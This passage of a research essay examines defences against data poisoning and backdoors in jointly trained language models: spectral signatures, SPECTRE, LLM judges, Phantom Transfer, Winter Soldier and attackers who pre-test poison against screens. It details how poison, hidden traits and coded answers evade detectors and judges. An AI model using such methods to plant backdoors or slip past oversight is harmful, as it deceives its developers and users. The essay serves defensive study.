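| 2 poisoned | (0, 10) | (0, 8) | 64 |

Now suppose there are 200 clean documents, 50 at each corner, and still two poisoned ones. The squared horizontal positions add up to 1,800 and the squared vertical positions to about 398, so the top singular vector is horizontal. Every clean document scores 9 and the poisoned ones score 0, so the poisoned documents now look the least suspicious, although their positions have not changed. In this example, the method fails once the poisoned share drops below 8%.

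Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They put a small mark, such as a single coloured pixel, on images from one class, labelled them as another class, and added them to the training data. The poisoned images equalled 5% or 10% of the number of clean images with the same label. In nine of the 16 runs in their main results, the method removed every poisoned image. In the worst run it missed 57 of about 250, but the retrained model gave the planted answer on only 2.0% of marked test images, down from 74.2%. By comparison, a model trained on clean data gave that answer on 1.2%.

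The method in "Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks" failed when applied directly to the images. The paper suggests that training strengthens the signal because the mark alone is enough to predict the planted label.

### How far away the poison must be

Tran and colleagues also prove that the method works if the poisoned examples are far enough from the clean ones. Let ε be the poisoned share of the data and D the distance between the average clean representation and the average poisoned one. Let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The condition is

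D² ≥ 6σ² ÷ ε

When this condition holds, some cutoff along the top direction misses less than a fraction ε of the poisoned examples and flags less than the same fraction of the clean ones.

The condition depends on ε because the gap between the groups adds ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance along the line between them. At the required distance, this is almost 6σ², while the variation within the groups contributes at most σ². The top singular vector must therefore point largely towards the poison. Rarer poison needs a wider gap to have the same effect.

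| Poisoned share | Distance that guarantees separation |
|---|---|
| 5% | 11σ |
| 1% | 24σ |
| 0.1% | 77σ |
| 0.00005% (250 documents in 500 million) | about 3,500σ |

This version of the condition assumes that the defender knows the true averages and variances. A real dataset gives only estimates of them, so Tran and colleagues replace the 6 with a 10 and require the number of examples, n, to be at least of the order of d log n ÷ ε, where d is how many numbers make up each representation. The number of poisoned examples, εn, must therefore be at least of the order of d log n. With 500 million documents and representations of 1,024 numbers, d log n is about 20,000. The proof doesn't specify the constant factor, but 250 poisoned documents appear to be far too few for the guarantee to apply, however far they lie from the clean ones.

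The method can still work when these conditions are not met, but it is no longer guaranteed to. In the example with ten documents, σ is 3 and the poison is 20% of the data, so the guarantee requires a distance of about 16. The method found the poisoned documents even though they were only 10 away. It also seems to have worked without the guarantee in one of Tran and colleagues' experiments, which labelled marked planes as birds. Their published averages imply a gap of roughly 4σ, and the condition requires about 8σ, yet their plot of the scores shows the two groups clearly separated.

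A rougher calculation shows when the method is likely to fail. Suppose clean documents hardly vary in the poison's direction but have variance σ² in some other direction. The poison's direction becomes the top one only if D is more than about σ ÷ √ε, which is 32σ when 0.1% of documents are poisoned and about 1,400σ when 250 in 500 million are. Below this distance, the scores mainly measure some natural difference between clean documents, which in a national corpus might be the difference between two languages or between program code and prose.

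Tran and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem by merging cats and dogs into a single "pets" class. The method still removed all or nearly all of the poison, but a class of two kinds of animal is far more uniform than a national corpus.

### SPECTRE and attacks that blend in

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) developed SPECTRE to address natural variation. It estimates the average and spread of the clean examples using robust statistics, which a few corrupted examples cannot shift far. It then rescales the representations so that clean examples vary about equally in every direction, which makes the extra variation from the poison easier to detect.

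In the example with 200 clean documents, rescaling would divide the horizontal positions by 3. The vertical direction would then be the top one again, with the poisoned documents scoring about 98 and the clean ones at most 1.2. Rescaling helps when the poisoned documents are far from the clean ones in some direction that natural variation hides, but not when they lie among the clean ones.

Qi and colleagues designed two attacks on image classifiers to produce that situation. In both, some training images carried the trigger but kept their correct labels, so the model could not rely on the trigger alone. The triggers in the training images were also fainter and more varied than the one used later to activate the backdoor. The attacker controlled only the training data, as a contributing state would.

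Each attack used 150 mislabelled images, about 3% of a CIFAR-10 class. The table shows the share of these images that each method removed and, for comparison, the results for six standard attacks.

| Attack | Spectral signatures: recall | SPECTRE: recall |
|---|---|---|
| Six standard attacks | 53.8% to 98.0% | 96.4% to 100% |
| Blending attack (a faint image laid over the photograph) | 13.3% | 6.9% |
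| Patch attack (small faint patches) | 10.0% | 0.0% |

Against attacks not designed to evade it, SPECTRE clearly outperformed the original method. It also removed at most 0.5% of the clean images in the poisoned sets, while the original removed 4.2% to 4.5%. SPECTRE did slightly worse than the original against the two new attacks. After SPECTRE screening, the blending attack still worked on 69.0% of test images and the patch attack on 94.8%.

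Before any screening, the blending attack designed to evade detection worked 76.5% of the time, compared with 89.0% for an ordinary blending attack. The new attacks also became much easier to detect when Qi and colleagues used as many as 1,000 mislabelled images. This limit would help against a behaviour that takes a lot of poison to plant, but it is less reassuring against a backdoor that needs only a few hundred documents.

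Recall, the share of poison removed, can be a poor predictor of harm. The original method removed 63.5% of the poison in one standard attack and 62.9% in another. After retraining, the first attack worked on 1.1% of test images and the second on 96.4%.

### Tests on models that read and write code

Code models are closer to language models than image classifiers are. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested the original method on models that either summarised code or predicted a function's name. They compared three kinds of trigger. The first was a fixed piece of code that has no effect when the program runs, and the second was code of the same sort that varied from example to example. The third, which they call adaptive, renamed the variables in each example differently, using names that a separate small model associated with the planted answer.

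When they removed as many examples as were poisoned, average recall was as follows:

| Trigger | Summarising code | Predicting function names |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 94.7% | 89.3% |
| Varied code | 95.0% | 74.5% |
| Adaptive variable names | 1.4% | 29.8% |

Recall also tended to fall as the poison became rarer, though not steadily. With the varied-code trigger, the method caught 89.0% of the poison on the summary task and 86.8% on the naming task when 5% of the examples were poisoned. It caught none on either task when 0.5% were poisoned, a rate still 10,000 times that of 250 poisoned documents in 500 million.

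In *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024) used a version of the method that needs no class labels. They fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter code-writing model on Python files, some of them poisoned to make it suggest insecure code. They averaged the model's last hidden layer over all the tokens in each file and scored the whole dataset at once. Removing the highest-scoring 2% of files caught more than half of the poison in all but one of their attacks, which looks promising for a corpus without labels.

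However, they noticed that the original files scored about as high as the poisoned copies made from them, and that some clean files containing the trigger scored very low. Their attacks had used about 70 near-copies of each original file, and they suspected that the method was detecting the copying. They then ran it on poison with almost no near-duplicates. It did slightly worse than deleting files at random: removing the highest-scoring 2% of files caught only about 1.6% of the poison, and catching 80% would have meant deleting 86% of the dataset.

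Most of the attacks remained effective without the near-copies, although two became much weaker. This makes the first result much less impressive, because MinHash could have found the near-copies without a trained model. Rubel and colleagues looked only at the last hidden layer and acknowledge that another layer might work better. But they point out that a defender who does not know the attack cannot tell which layer to choose.

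### Whether better settings would help

Some of these failures may come from poor settings. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, varied the number of singular vectors used for scoring, the model that supplied the representations and the share of data removed. They tested 28 settings against three kinds of trigger, with 1%, 5% and 10% of the data poisoned. For every combination, they retrained a model on the remaining data and measured whether the attack still worked.

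They judged the usual settings suboptimal in six of the nine scenarios, although in one of those the attack failed either way. No setting was best in every scenario, but choosing better settings sometimes made a large difference. With the varied-code trigger at a 5% share, the attack success rate after screening was 100% with the usual settings and 4.3% with the best ones.

The number of singular vectors mattered most when the poison was rare. At a 1% share, attacks succeeded 97.8% of the time on average when the method used one to three vectors, but 10.8% when it used ten or more. As the two-dimensional example suggests, this may be because poison too rare to determine the top direction can still determine a later one, which a score that uses several directions can pick up. Le and colleagues report that fewer vectors work better at shares of 5% and 10%, but those differences were small compared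 with the uncertainty in their averages.

It is unclear how much using more directions would help with a contributed corpus. If the poison makes up less than a millionth of the text, it might not dominate even the fiftieth direction. Each added direction also brings in more natural variation among clean documents. Rubel and colleagues found that using up to ten vectors made little difference in their tests.

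Le and colleagues also question whether adaptive triggers are the greater danger. At a 5% share, with the best settings for each trigger, the adaptive attack never worked after screening, while the fixed trigger still worked 28.1% of the time. Slightly more of the adaptive poison survived screening, so the attack probably failed because a model learns an adaptive trigger less easily from a few examples. A screen with moderate recall could therefore still defeat a well-hidden attack if hiding the trigger also makes it harder to learn.

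But Le and colleagues chose the best settings by measuring how often each attack succeeded, which requires knowing the trigger, and a project screening a state's text would not know it. The project could tune the method on test poison it planted itself, but the settings might not suit a different attack. Even when the attack was known, tuning did not always work. On Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a newer model, with 1% of the examples poisoned, better settings reduced the success rate of the varied-code attack only from 100% to 50%, and the fixed trigger still worked every time.

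### Use as an ingestion screen

A contributed corpus has no class labels, so a project could score it all at once, as Rubel and colleagues did with their dataset. But it would lose two advantages of labels. Examples with the same label are more alike than examples from across the dataset, and all the poison for one target falls into a single class. In CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images make up 5% of a class but 0.5% of the dataset.

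Topics could partly replace labels. In the earlier example with 50,000 topics, the guaranteed distance falls to about 16σ if all 250 poisoned documents are in one topic, and σ is also smaller because it measures variation only within that topic. If the state puts each poisoned document in a different topic, the distance rises to about 245σ, and no topic has a group of poisoned documents to stretch the data in a common direction.

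This method needs a trained model, but the project can use a small trial model. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. If the joint model has 500 billion parameters and one state supplies a tenth of the text, training a one-billion-parameter model on that state's text takes about 1/5,000 as much compute as training the joint model. The project must also run every document through the trial model to record its representation, but this takes less compute than training the trial model, so a project able to train the joint model could do both.

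A more serious problem is that the small model may not learn the planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor worked about equally well at every model size, but Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor was much weaker in their smallest model than in their largest, which had 4 billion parameters. A trial model that has barely learned a behaviour may have no distinct representation of the documents that teach it. The project could use a 4-billion-parameter trial model for less than a thousandth of the joint model's computing, but it would not know whether that model was large enough to learn an unknown behaviour.

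Some planted behaviours may appear only after the poisoned text is mixed with clean text, as in Clarke and colleagues' experiments. The project could therefore train the trial model on all the states' text and score only the suspect contribution. This would not lower the poisoned share of the documents scored, but the training would take more compute.

None of these five studies tested the method on pretraining text. Each model learned from one fairly uniform kind of data, and the poisoned share was thousands of times higher than a careful poisoner might need. The method seems unlikely to catch an adaptive poisoner who hides a few hundred documents in a national corpus, given the results on varied poison and the very small share of poisoned documents. It seems more likely to work on a small, uniform fine-tuning set, where a few hundred poisoned examples would be a noticeable share.

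The method also cannot establish whether a contributor planted anything, because it removes a fixed number of documents even when none are poisoned. When Qi and colleagues ran the original version on a dataset with no poison, it discarded 15.0% of the images, while SPECTRE discarded 1.5%. If a project assumed that at most 0.1% of a contribution was poisoned, the original rule would remove 750,000 of the 500 million documents, whether or not the state had planted any.

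## Poison with nothing odd in any one document

The screens described so far depend on some visible difference between poisoned and clean text. But training data can change a model even when every document in it is harmless and looks ordinary. The change comes from many documents together, so reading any one of them reveals little. Most of the evidence for this comes from fine-tuning.

### Traits passed on through unrelated text

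*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025) drew attention to the problem by showing that one language model can pass a trait to another through text unrelated to the trait (as explained in *Phantom Transfer*; Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026). For instance, fine-tuning a model on strings of random numbers from a model that liked owls could make it like owls too.

The effect seemed to be limited to closely related models. It almost disappeared when GPT-4o wrote the data and researchers trained Qwen, a model from a different developer, on it. One explanation is that the effect requires both models to start from the same initial parameters. If so, a joint project has some protection during pretraining, because a state cannot generate text with a copy of a model that does not exist yet. The protection is weaker during fine-tuning, when each partner may have a copy of the pretrained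 model and could use it to write the data it contributes.

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, relied on a different effect, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject changes its behaviour far beyond that subject. Draganov and colleagues give the example of a model that took on a Hitler persona after being trained on facts about Hitler. An inductive backdoor is one a model infers by generalising from its training data, so the data need not demonstrate the planted behaviour.

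### The Phantom Transfer attack

Draganov and colleagues tried to pass hidden traits between unrelated models through an ordinary-looking dataset. They started with the prompts in Alpaca, a public fine-tuning set of 52,000 examples. A "teacher" model, either Gemma-3-12B or GPT-4.1, answered these prompts briefly, with a separate instruction to show positive sentiment towards one target. The targets were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom.

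The researchers then deleted every answer that referred to the target or that a language model rated as at all favourable to it. The remaining examples looked like a dataset for teaching brevity. In one, the question was what an API is, and the answer was "A software intermediary."

They fine-tuned four "student" models on the result: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B. They asked each student 50 questions of the form "Name your favourite ..." and counted how often it named the target. Students trained on answers written without the hidden instruction rarely named it. The poisoned data worked for nearly every combination of teacher, student and target. With Gemma-3 as the teacher, GPT-4.1 named the target in 33% to 80% of its answers, even after the researchers removed a random tenth of the data. The main exception was the pro-Stalin dataset produced with GPT-4.1 as the teacher,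 which was ineffective.

Three more student models, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, named Reagan or Catholicism in 6% to 96% of answers, so the strength of the effect is hard to predict. Still, a contributing state would have an obvious reason to want a model to have a lasting preference for a country or leader, and this attack produced such a preference without any text that openly argued for it.

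### Language-model judges

A *language-model judge* is a screen that asks a language model to assess each document, with instructions on what to look for. Unlike a screen based on word counts or perplexity scores, it can take into account what the document means. Draganov and colleagues tested two versions based on GPT-5.1-mini. The uninformed judge first read 1,000 examples and listed suspicious themes, then removed examples that matched them. The informed judge received a full description of the attack, including the target, the method and the name of the teacher model.

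They also tested a word-frequency screen, which flags examples containing words that are unusually common in the suspect dataset. The uninformed version compared word counts with those in the original Alpaca answers, and the informed version with those in a clean set of brief answers to the same prompts.

These screens worked well on other poisoned datasets. On one that contained a conspicuous trigger word, both uninformed screens caught every poisoned example, though the judge also flagged 6% of the clean ones. On Betley and colleagues' Hitler dataset, both informed screens caught everything and flagged almost no clean text. Considering meaning helped on another of their datasets, about Israeli dishes, where the informed judge caught all of the poison and the informed word-frequency screen caught none.

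Neither screen did well against Phantom Transfer. The table shows recall on the datasets that Gemma-3 wrote.

| Screen | Reagan | Stalin | Catholicism | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency, uninformed | 4.3% | 4.2% | 4.1% | 5.1% |
| Word frequency, informed | 4.4% | 4.3% | 4.4% | 5.4% |
| Judge, uninformed | 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Judge, informed | 2.3% | 2.8% | 1.4% | 5.8% |

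The uninformed word-frequency screen had a cutoff chosen to flag 5% of clean text, so it did no better than chance. The uninformed judge did worse than chance, because it flagged 7.8% of the clean version of the dataset. The judges' recall was low partly because the researchers had already used GPT-5.1-mini to remove suspicious answers when they made the poison, so the judges were screening text that had passed a very similar test.

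Some of the answers that the informed judge removed suggest how the attack might work. When asked for three things people forget when planning a party, the pro-British teacher wrote "Ice. Bin liners. Extension cords." An American would probably have written "trash bags". The text had some connection to its target, but the clue in any one answer was too faint to justify rejecting it.

A test of a whole dataset could detect poisoning that is too faint to detect in any single answer. Suppose that 1% of clean answers contain a distinctively British word and 2% of poisoned ones do. A British word in one answer is weak evidence of poisoning. But in a set of 50,000 answers, about 1,000 would contain such a word if the set were poisoned and about 500 if it were clean, a difference of more than 20 standard deviations. Counting British words would not help with a corpus contributed by Britain, which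 would contain many of them whether or not anyone had poisoned it.

A judge's false positives are a bigger obstacle than the computing it needs. Reading a token takes roughly a third as much computing as training a model of the same size on it. In the earlier example of a 500-billion-parameter joint model, a 10-billion-parameter judge could read one state's whole contribution with about 1/1,500 of the computing that training the joint model takes. But at a false positive rate of 7.8%, it would flag 39 million of 500 million clean documents.

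Judges are probably most useful against poison whose meaning is strange, such as Hu and colleagues' documents linking a company's name to a command.

### Clustering, spectral methods and paraphrasing

Draganov and colleagues also tried four screens that compare examples' embeddings: activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and isolation forest. Isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random and flags examples that take few splits to isolate. They also trained a classifier on samples of the actual poison, which no real defender would have. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after each treatment.

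| Treatment | Reagan | Stalin | Catholicism | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% removed | 78% | 59% | 66% | 36% |
| Activation clustering | 64% | 49% | 56% | 30% |
| Spectral signatures | 78% | 65% | 72% | 36% |
| SPECTRE | 82% | 57% | 56% | 36% |
| Isolation forest | 68% | 76% | 50% | 32% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 56% | 0% | 34% | 36% |
| Every answer paraphrased | 24% | 22% | 32% | 52% |

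None of the four embedding screens made much difference, but this was not a fair test. Every example in these datasets was poisoned, so there were no clean examples to compare with the poison. The embeddings also came from a general-purpose encoder, whereas activation clustering and spectral signatures were designed to use a model trained on the suspect data. The results do not show how these methods would handle the same poison mixed into a mostly clean corpus.

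The classifier's failure is more informative. It had to sort examples into five classes, one clean and one for each target, and was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Individual examples contained little that a 4-billion-parameter model could use to identify the poison, even after training on labelled samples.

Paraphrasing treats all the data rather than screening it. GPT-5.1-mini rewrote every answer, which cut GPT-4.1 Mini's mentions of the target by half or more in three cases. Mentions of the United Kingdom appeared to increase, but this could be chance, since each figure rests on about 50 questions. For GPT-4.1, mentions fell by 6 to 25 percentage points. Draganov and colleagues call the effect marginal, which seems too dismissive for some of these figures, though much of the preference usually survived.

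The survival suggests that the signal lies more in what the answers say and how they frame it than in their exact wording. Draganov and colleagues propose that models from different developers learn similar associations during pretraining, which would explain why the trait passes between unrelated models, but they have not identified the features responsible. When they produced the sentiment by altering the teacher's internal activations, its answers openly praised the target but usually affected the students less, which is hard to explain.

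A project could paraphrase a fine-tuning set, but paraphrasing a national corpus would discard the original wording of its laws, novels and newspapers, which is much of the reason for wanting the corpus.

### A large share of the data

The effect of Phantom Transfer depends on the percentage of examples that are poisoned, unlike the backdoors that need a near-constant number of poisoned documents. Two training sets that were each 40% poisoned had about the same effect, though one had 5,000 examples and the other 10,000. With 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, the student named the target more than half the time, compared with less than 20% of the time for 5,000 answers to prompts that allowed less freedom.

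The same researchers made a backdoored version in which hints of Reagan in a prompt triggered a preference for Catholicism. The backdoor survived both the informed judge and paraphrasing, but half of the training examples were poisoned. Using Catholicism as the trigger and Reagan as the target worked much less well.

This is the main reason not to apply the results directly to pretraining. A few hundred examples of this kind would probably have no effect on a large mixed corpus, and a state that supplies a tenth of the text cannot make up 40% of it. The danger is greater if one partner writes most of a fine-tuning set or supplies most of the text in its own language. The study did not test whether a preference learned in one language would appear in others.

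The answers were also very short, which suits some fine-tuning sets but few other kinds of text. Draganov and colleagues thought the poisoned answers looked harmless, but did not test whether independent human reviewers would notice a pattern.

### A planted response that never appears

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) poisoned pretraining data for a defensive purpose. They wanted the owner of a dataset to be able to plant a secret in it and later check whether somebody had trained a model on it. The secret was a random sequence of tokens that a model should produce in response to another random sequence. They chose the poisoned texts so that training on them would adjust a model's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the secret. The secret never appears in the training data, so a search for the planted response would find nothing.

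The models had 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters and were trained from scratch, with poison making up less than 0.005% of the tokens. In the largest model, tokens from the secret response were among the top 20 predictions so often that the odds of this happening by chance were below 1 in 10^55. This is a weaker result than making the model produce the secret outright, because a token counted as correct even if it wasn't the model's first choice.

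A conventional screen could still have removed the poison, because the poisoned documents are jumbles of unrelated words. In an earlier version of the paper, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) ran a standard quality classifier, which rated every poisoned text as low quality. They also report an average perplexity of 8.6 and conclude that a perplexity filter would work. A perplexity of 8.6 would mean the text was very predictable, so they probably reported its natural logarithm, which would make the actual perplexity about 5,400.

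The poisoned sample printed in *Winter Soldier* also repeats a few words from the secret sequence, including "fulfil" and "Walter", which a word count might reveal. In one experiment, the researchers had to include each poisoned text about twice to reach their chosen dose, so deduplication would have roughly halved it. The paper shows that a screen cannot rely on finding the planted response in the data, but its poison is easy to spot for other reasons. Nobody has yet combined this method with fluent text.

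Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *Stealth Pretraining Seeding(SPS) for planting Logic Landmines During LLM Training*, but support it with weaker evidence. They describe an attack called PermaFrost, in which many small, harmless-looking fragments on websites would together plant a backdoor during pretraining. They did not test this, but instead fine-tuned six models on examples that paired a conspicuous trigger with openly harmful answers. The judges above caught this kind of poison easily.

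Even this backdoor barely worked. The trigger changed a refusal into compliance for 12% to 24% of harmful prompts, depending on the model, but changed compliance into a refusal for 15% to 27%. Averaged over the six models, both rates were about 20%. These percentages are also what one would expect by chance, because each model was tested on only 33 prompts and its answers were partly random. The results are no evidence that scattered harmless fragments can plant a backdoor, or that a screen would miss them.

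### Judging documents one at a time

In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) make a general argument about pointwise screens. There are usually several normal ways to write a text, so someone who systematically chooses among them can put information into a dataset without writing anything unusual.

Suppose honest football reports use the word "match" half the time and "game" the other half, and a contributor sends 250 reports about one club that all say "game". Each report is normal on its own, and the link between the club and the word appears only across the collection. A screen that checks each document separately could not reject these reports without also rejecting honest ones like them.

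If an honest contributor would be equally likely to send each poisoned document, a screen that scores documents one at a time has recall equal to its false positive rate. This extends the argument about a poisoner who matches the perplexity of clean text to every score that a screen could compute from a single document, including a judge's verdict.

Davies and colleagues tested the idea on OpenAI's fine-tuning service, with data that taught GPT-4o to convey answers to prohibited multiple-choice questions through its choice of ordinary phrases. In one version, the model conveyed the right answer to 98.4% of the questions in one set. A judge looking for anything suspicious blocked almost none of these exchanges, but it blocked 66% to 77% of those from two older attacks that used visible codes. The experiments covered only multiple-choice answers, and the user who trained the model was also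 the one who questioned it, whereas a state would be poisoning a model for everyone.

The argument does not rule out screens that compare documents. In the football example, the correlation between the club and "game" would have a z-score of about 16. Davies and colleagues made such links harder to find by using several interchangeable phrases for each answer, and the model still learned the scheme with up to nine phrases per answer. They expect pretraining data to be especially hard to defend, because nobody can examine every sizeable subset of it. They are right about arbitrary subsets, but duplicate detectors already search huge corpora for one kind of resemblance, so the practical difficulty is knowing which kind to look for.

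Draganov and colleagues later rebuilt two of these attacks with harmless questions and gave a GPT-5 judge a description of each scheme, including which phrase stood for which answer. The judge removed all 1,035 coded examples from each dataset and none of the ordinary ones, but a project would not normally know what a contributor's coded phrases stand for.

### Backdoors and natural patterns

Comparing documents raises another problem, because honest data also contains patterns that act like backdoors. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* demonstrates this with an image classifier. Some of the cats in its training pictures had hats pasted on, and those pictures were still labeled as cats. The classifier tended to label other animals as cats when they wore hats. An honest collection could contain many correctly labeled pictures of cats in hats.

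Some triggers arise without an attacker. The pictures labelled "tennis ball" in ImageNet, a widely used image collection, can cause a model trained on them to answer "tennis ball" when a ball is added to a picture of something else. A detector that looks only at the data cannot distinguish a planted pattern of this kind from a natural one, so every detector needs some assumption. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

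*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* proposes an assumption that should be harder to violate, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. A feature is anything that an example either has or lacks, such as a hat. Let g(k) be how well a model does, on average, on examples with the feature after training on k other examples that have it. The feature's strength is the improvement from adding one more:

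s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A working backdoor must raise g from a low g(0) to a high g(p) with p poisoned examples. Its average strength is (g(p) − g(0)) ÷ p, which is large if the attack has a large effect with few examples. The paper argues that if some natural feature is stronger still, that feature would make an even better trigger, and a detector would have no basis for singling out the planted one.

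The detector trains many models on random subsets of the data and estimates how much each training example affects the model's output on every other. It then searches for a group of examples that strongly reinforce one another. On CIFAR-10, the experimenters trained 100,000 models for each of eight attack settings and removed the highest-scoring 10% of images, or 20% in one setting. Before screening, models correctly classified 11% to 76% of images containing the trigger. After screening, they correctly classified 83% to 85%, but their accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Another method, based on the assumption that poisoned examples do not improve a model's performance on clean ones, did slightly better in six settings but much worse in one.

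The assumption failed at first in a setting with a lot of poison. Random halves of the data contained so many poisoned images that adding another changed nothing, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training on subsets with 30% of the data solved the problem. A project that did not know how much poison to expect would have to try several subset sizes.

The procedure requires far too much computing for a contributed corpus. In the same example as before, training a one-billion-parameter model on half of one state's text would take about 1/10,000 of the computing needed to train the joint model. Doing so 100,000 times would take ten times as much computing as training the joint model.

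Even if a version that needed less compute existed, a careful state's backdoor might not satisfy the assumption. A backdoor that needs only 250 documents is a strong feature, but a national corpus contains many natural features that appear in about as many documents. For example, 250 documents might mention a village and teach the model where it is and who its mayor was. The model's answers about the village could improve as sharply as its response to a planted trigger. A detector that listed thousands of villages ahead of the backdoor would be correct by the paper's definition, but of little use to reviewers.

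A state that wants to instill a general preference can depart further from the assumption. In the Phantom Transfer experiments, 5,000 open-ended examples raised mentions of the target to a little over 50%, or about 0.01 percentage points per example. A newspaper's house style could easily have a larger effect per document. To hide poison this way, the state would have to plant a lot of it, because documents with such weak individual effects have to make up a large share of what the model learns from.

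## A contributor who can run the screens first

Many of the recall figures in the previous sections come from attacks designed without the tested screen in mind, so they measure how well a screen catches a contributor who is not trying to pass it. A state that can run the same software will discard every draft it flags and submit only the rest.

Suppose a screen catches 99% of a state's poisoned drafts, and the state needs 250 to get through. If it cannot run the screen itself, it must submit 25,000 documents, and a reviewer might find one of the 24,750 that are flagged. If it can, it tests the 25,000 drafts first and submits only the 250 that pass. The screen's recall on the submitted documents then falls from 99% to zero. This requires only drafting, which a language model can do in bulk.

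A state can test its drafts in advance against any screen whose result it can reproduce, including duplicate searches and clustering within its own contribution. It cannot reproduce comparisons with other states' text that it has not seen. The drafts that pass may also be worse at teaching the planted behaviour, which the state would have to check separately.

### Filters as constraints

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, were the first to study this problem systematically. They treated poisoning as an optimisation problem in which the defender's filters are constraints:

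choose P to maximise the trained model's error, subject to |P| = ε × |C| and s(x) < τ for every x in P

C is the clean data, P is the poison and ε is the amount of poison relative to clean data. A filter gives each example x an anomaly score s(x) and removes it if the score reaches the cutoff τ. The model trains on the rest. The attacker searches only among examples with s(x) < τ, which the filter would keep. Ordinary attacks don't include this condition, so the filter removes much of their poison.

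The attacks targeted linear classifiers, which choose between two labels by adding up weighted features such as word counts. The attacker could add up to 3% poisoned data, and each filter removed the most anomalous 5% of examples under each label. The table lists the five filters and how the attacks passed them.

| Filter | What it removes | How the poison passes |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from average | examples far from the average for their label | stays within the allowed distance |
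| Distance along one line | the same, measured only along the line joining the two labels' averages | stays within the allowed distance |
| Training loss | examples that a model trained on all the data fits badly | clusters together, so that the model learns to fit it |
| Singular vectors | examples lying outside the data's main directions of variation | clusters together, so that its own direction becomes a main one |
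| Nearest neighbours | examples far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | clusters together, so that each example has close neighbours |

In the Enron dataset of emails labelled as spam or not, 3% poison is about 124 messages. The best attack raised the classifier's error from 3% to 24%, whichever filter the defender used. On IMDB film reviews, the error rose from 12% to 29%. Existing attacks that were not designed to evade the filters had little effect once the filters were in place.

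One comparison shows how much an attacker gains by adapting to the filter. An earlier version of the best attack did not require its poison to have a low training loss, and on Enron the training-loss filter limited the error it caused to 10%. With that requirement added, the attack caused an error of 24% on the same data with the same amount of poison. Someone who had tested the filter only against the earlier version would have thought it fairly good.

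Koh and colleagues also proved that, under conditions that roughly hold for these filters, an attacker needs only two distinct poisoned examples, one for each label, repeated many times. Deleting exact copies would stop such an attack, but they point out that the attacker can make the copies differ by adding a little random noise.

The attacks barely affected a classifier that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, and on pictures of dogs and fish they raised the error only from 1% to 8%. The experiments also favoured the attacker, who knew the clean training data and the test set. The poisoned emails were lists of word counts that might not correspond to any grammatical sentence, so a person reading them could have noticed a problem.

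None of these error rates applies to a joint language model, where the poison would be a far smaller share of the data and would probably target one behaviour. A state could still use the same approach. It cannot calculate the best poison for a large neural network as precisely as for a linear classifier, but it can write fluent drafts with a language model and use the project's own screens to select among them.

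### How adaptive testing became normal

Researchers learned the same lesson from a series of broken defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a finished model misclassifies them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that in 2017 almost nobody tested a new defence against attacks designed for it. By 2018 about a third of defences had faced such a test, and by 2020 nearly all had. They got past all thirteen of the recent defences they examined.

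The original testers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues needed different attacks for different defences and concluded that nobody can automate this kind of testing. A joint project therefore could not show that its screens are robust by running a standard collection of known poison through them. It would need skilled people who fully understand how each screen works to spend time trying to beat it.

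The pattern continued with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke twelve defences against malicious prompts. Their attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most had reported success rates near zero.

Someone attacking a finished model sees within seconds whether an attempt has worked. A poisoner who can run the screens learns just as quickly whether a document passes them, but must train a model to learn whether the document does any harm. Poisoning is therefore slower to refine, though a state can take the time it needs.

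### Comments that did not improve with rewriting

One experiment seems to suggest the opposite. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites, hoping a crawler will collect them for training. They simulated this on stored copies of web pages, then ran the pages through the filters used to build Dolma 3, an open training dataset.

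Rule-based filters kept 28.8% of the pages with planted comments. A language filter kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what was left, so 5.5% of the pages survived all three. Removing duplicate documents made no difference. About 3.4% of crawled pages had comment sections, and the software that extracts text from a page preserved 71.9% of the planted comments. Multiplying 5.5%, 3.4% and 71.9% gives a comment aimed at a random page about a 0.13% chance of ending up in the training data. An attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 comments.

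Graf and colleagues then tested whether an attacker could raise the survival rate by adapting. They had GPT-4.1 write comments that spread false facts, defamed public figures or misstated which company had made a model. They ran each comment through the whole pipeline and gave GPT-4.1 the results so that it could write comments more likely to survive. The survival rate did not increase significantly over successive rounds.

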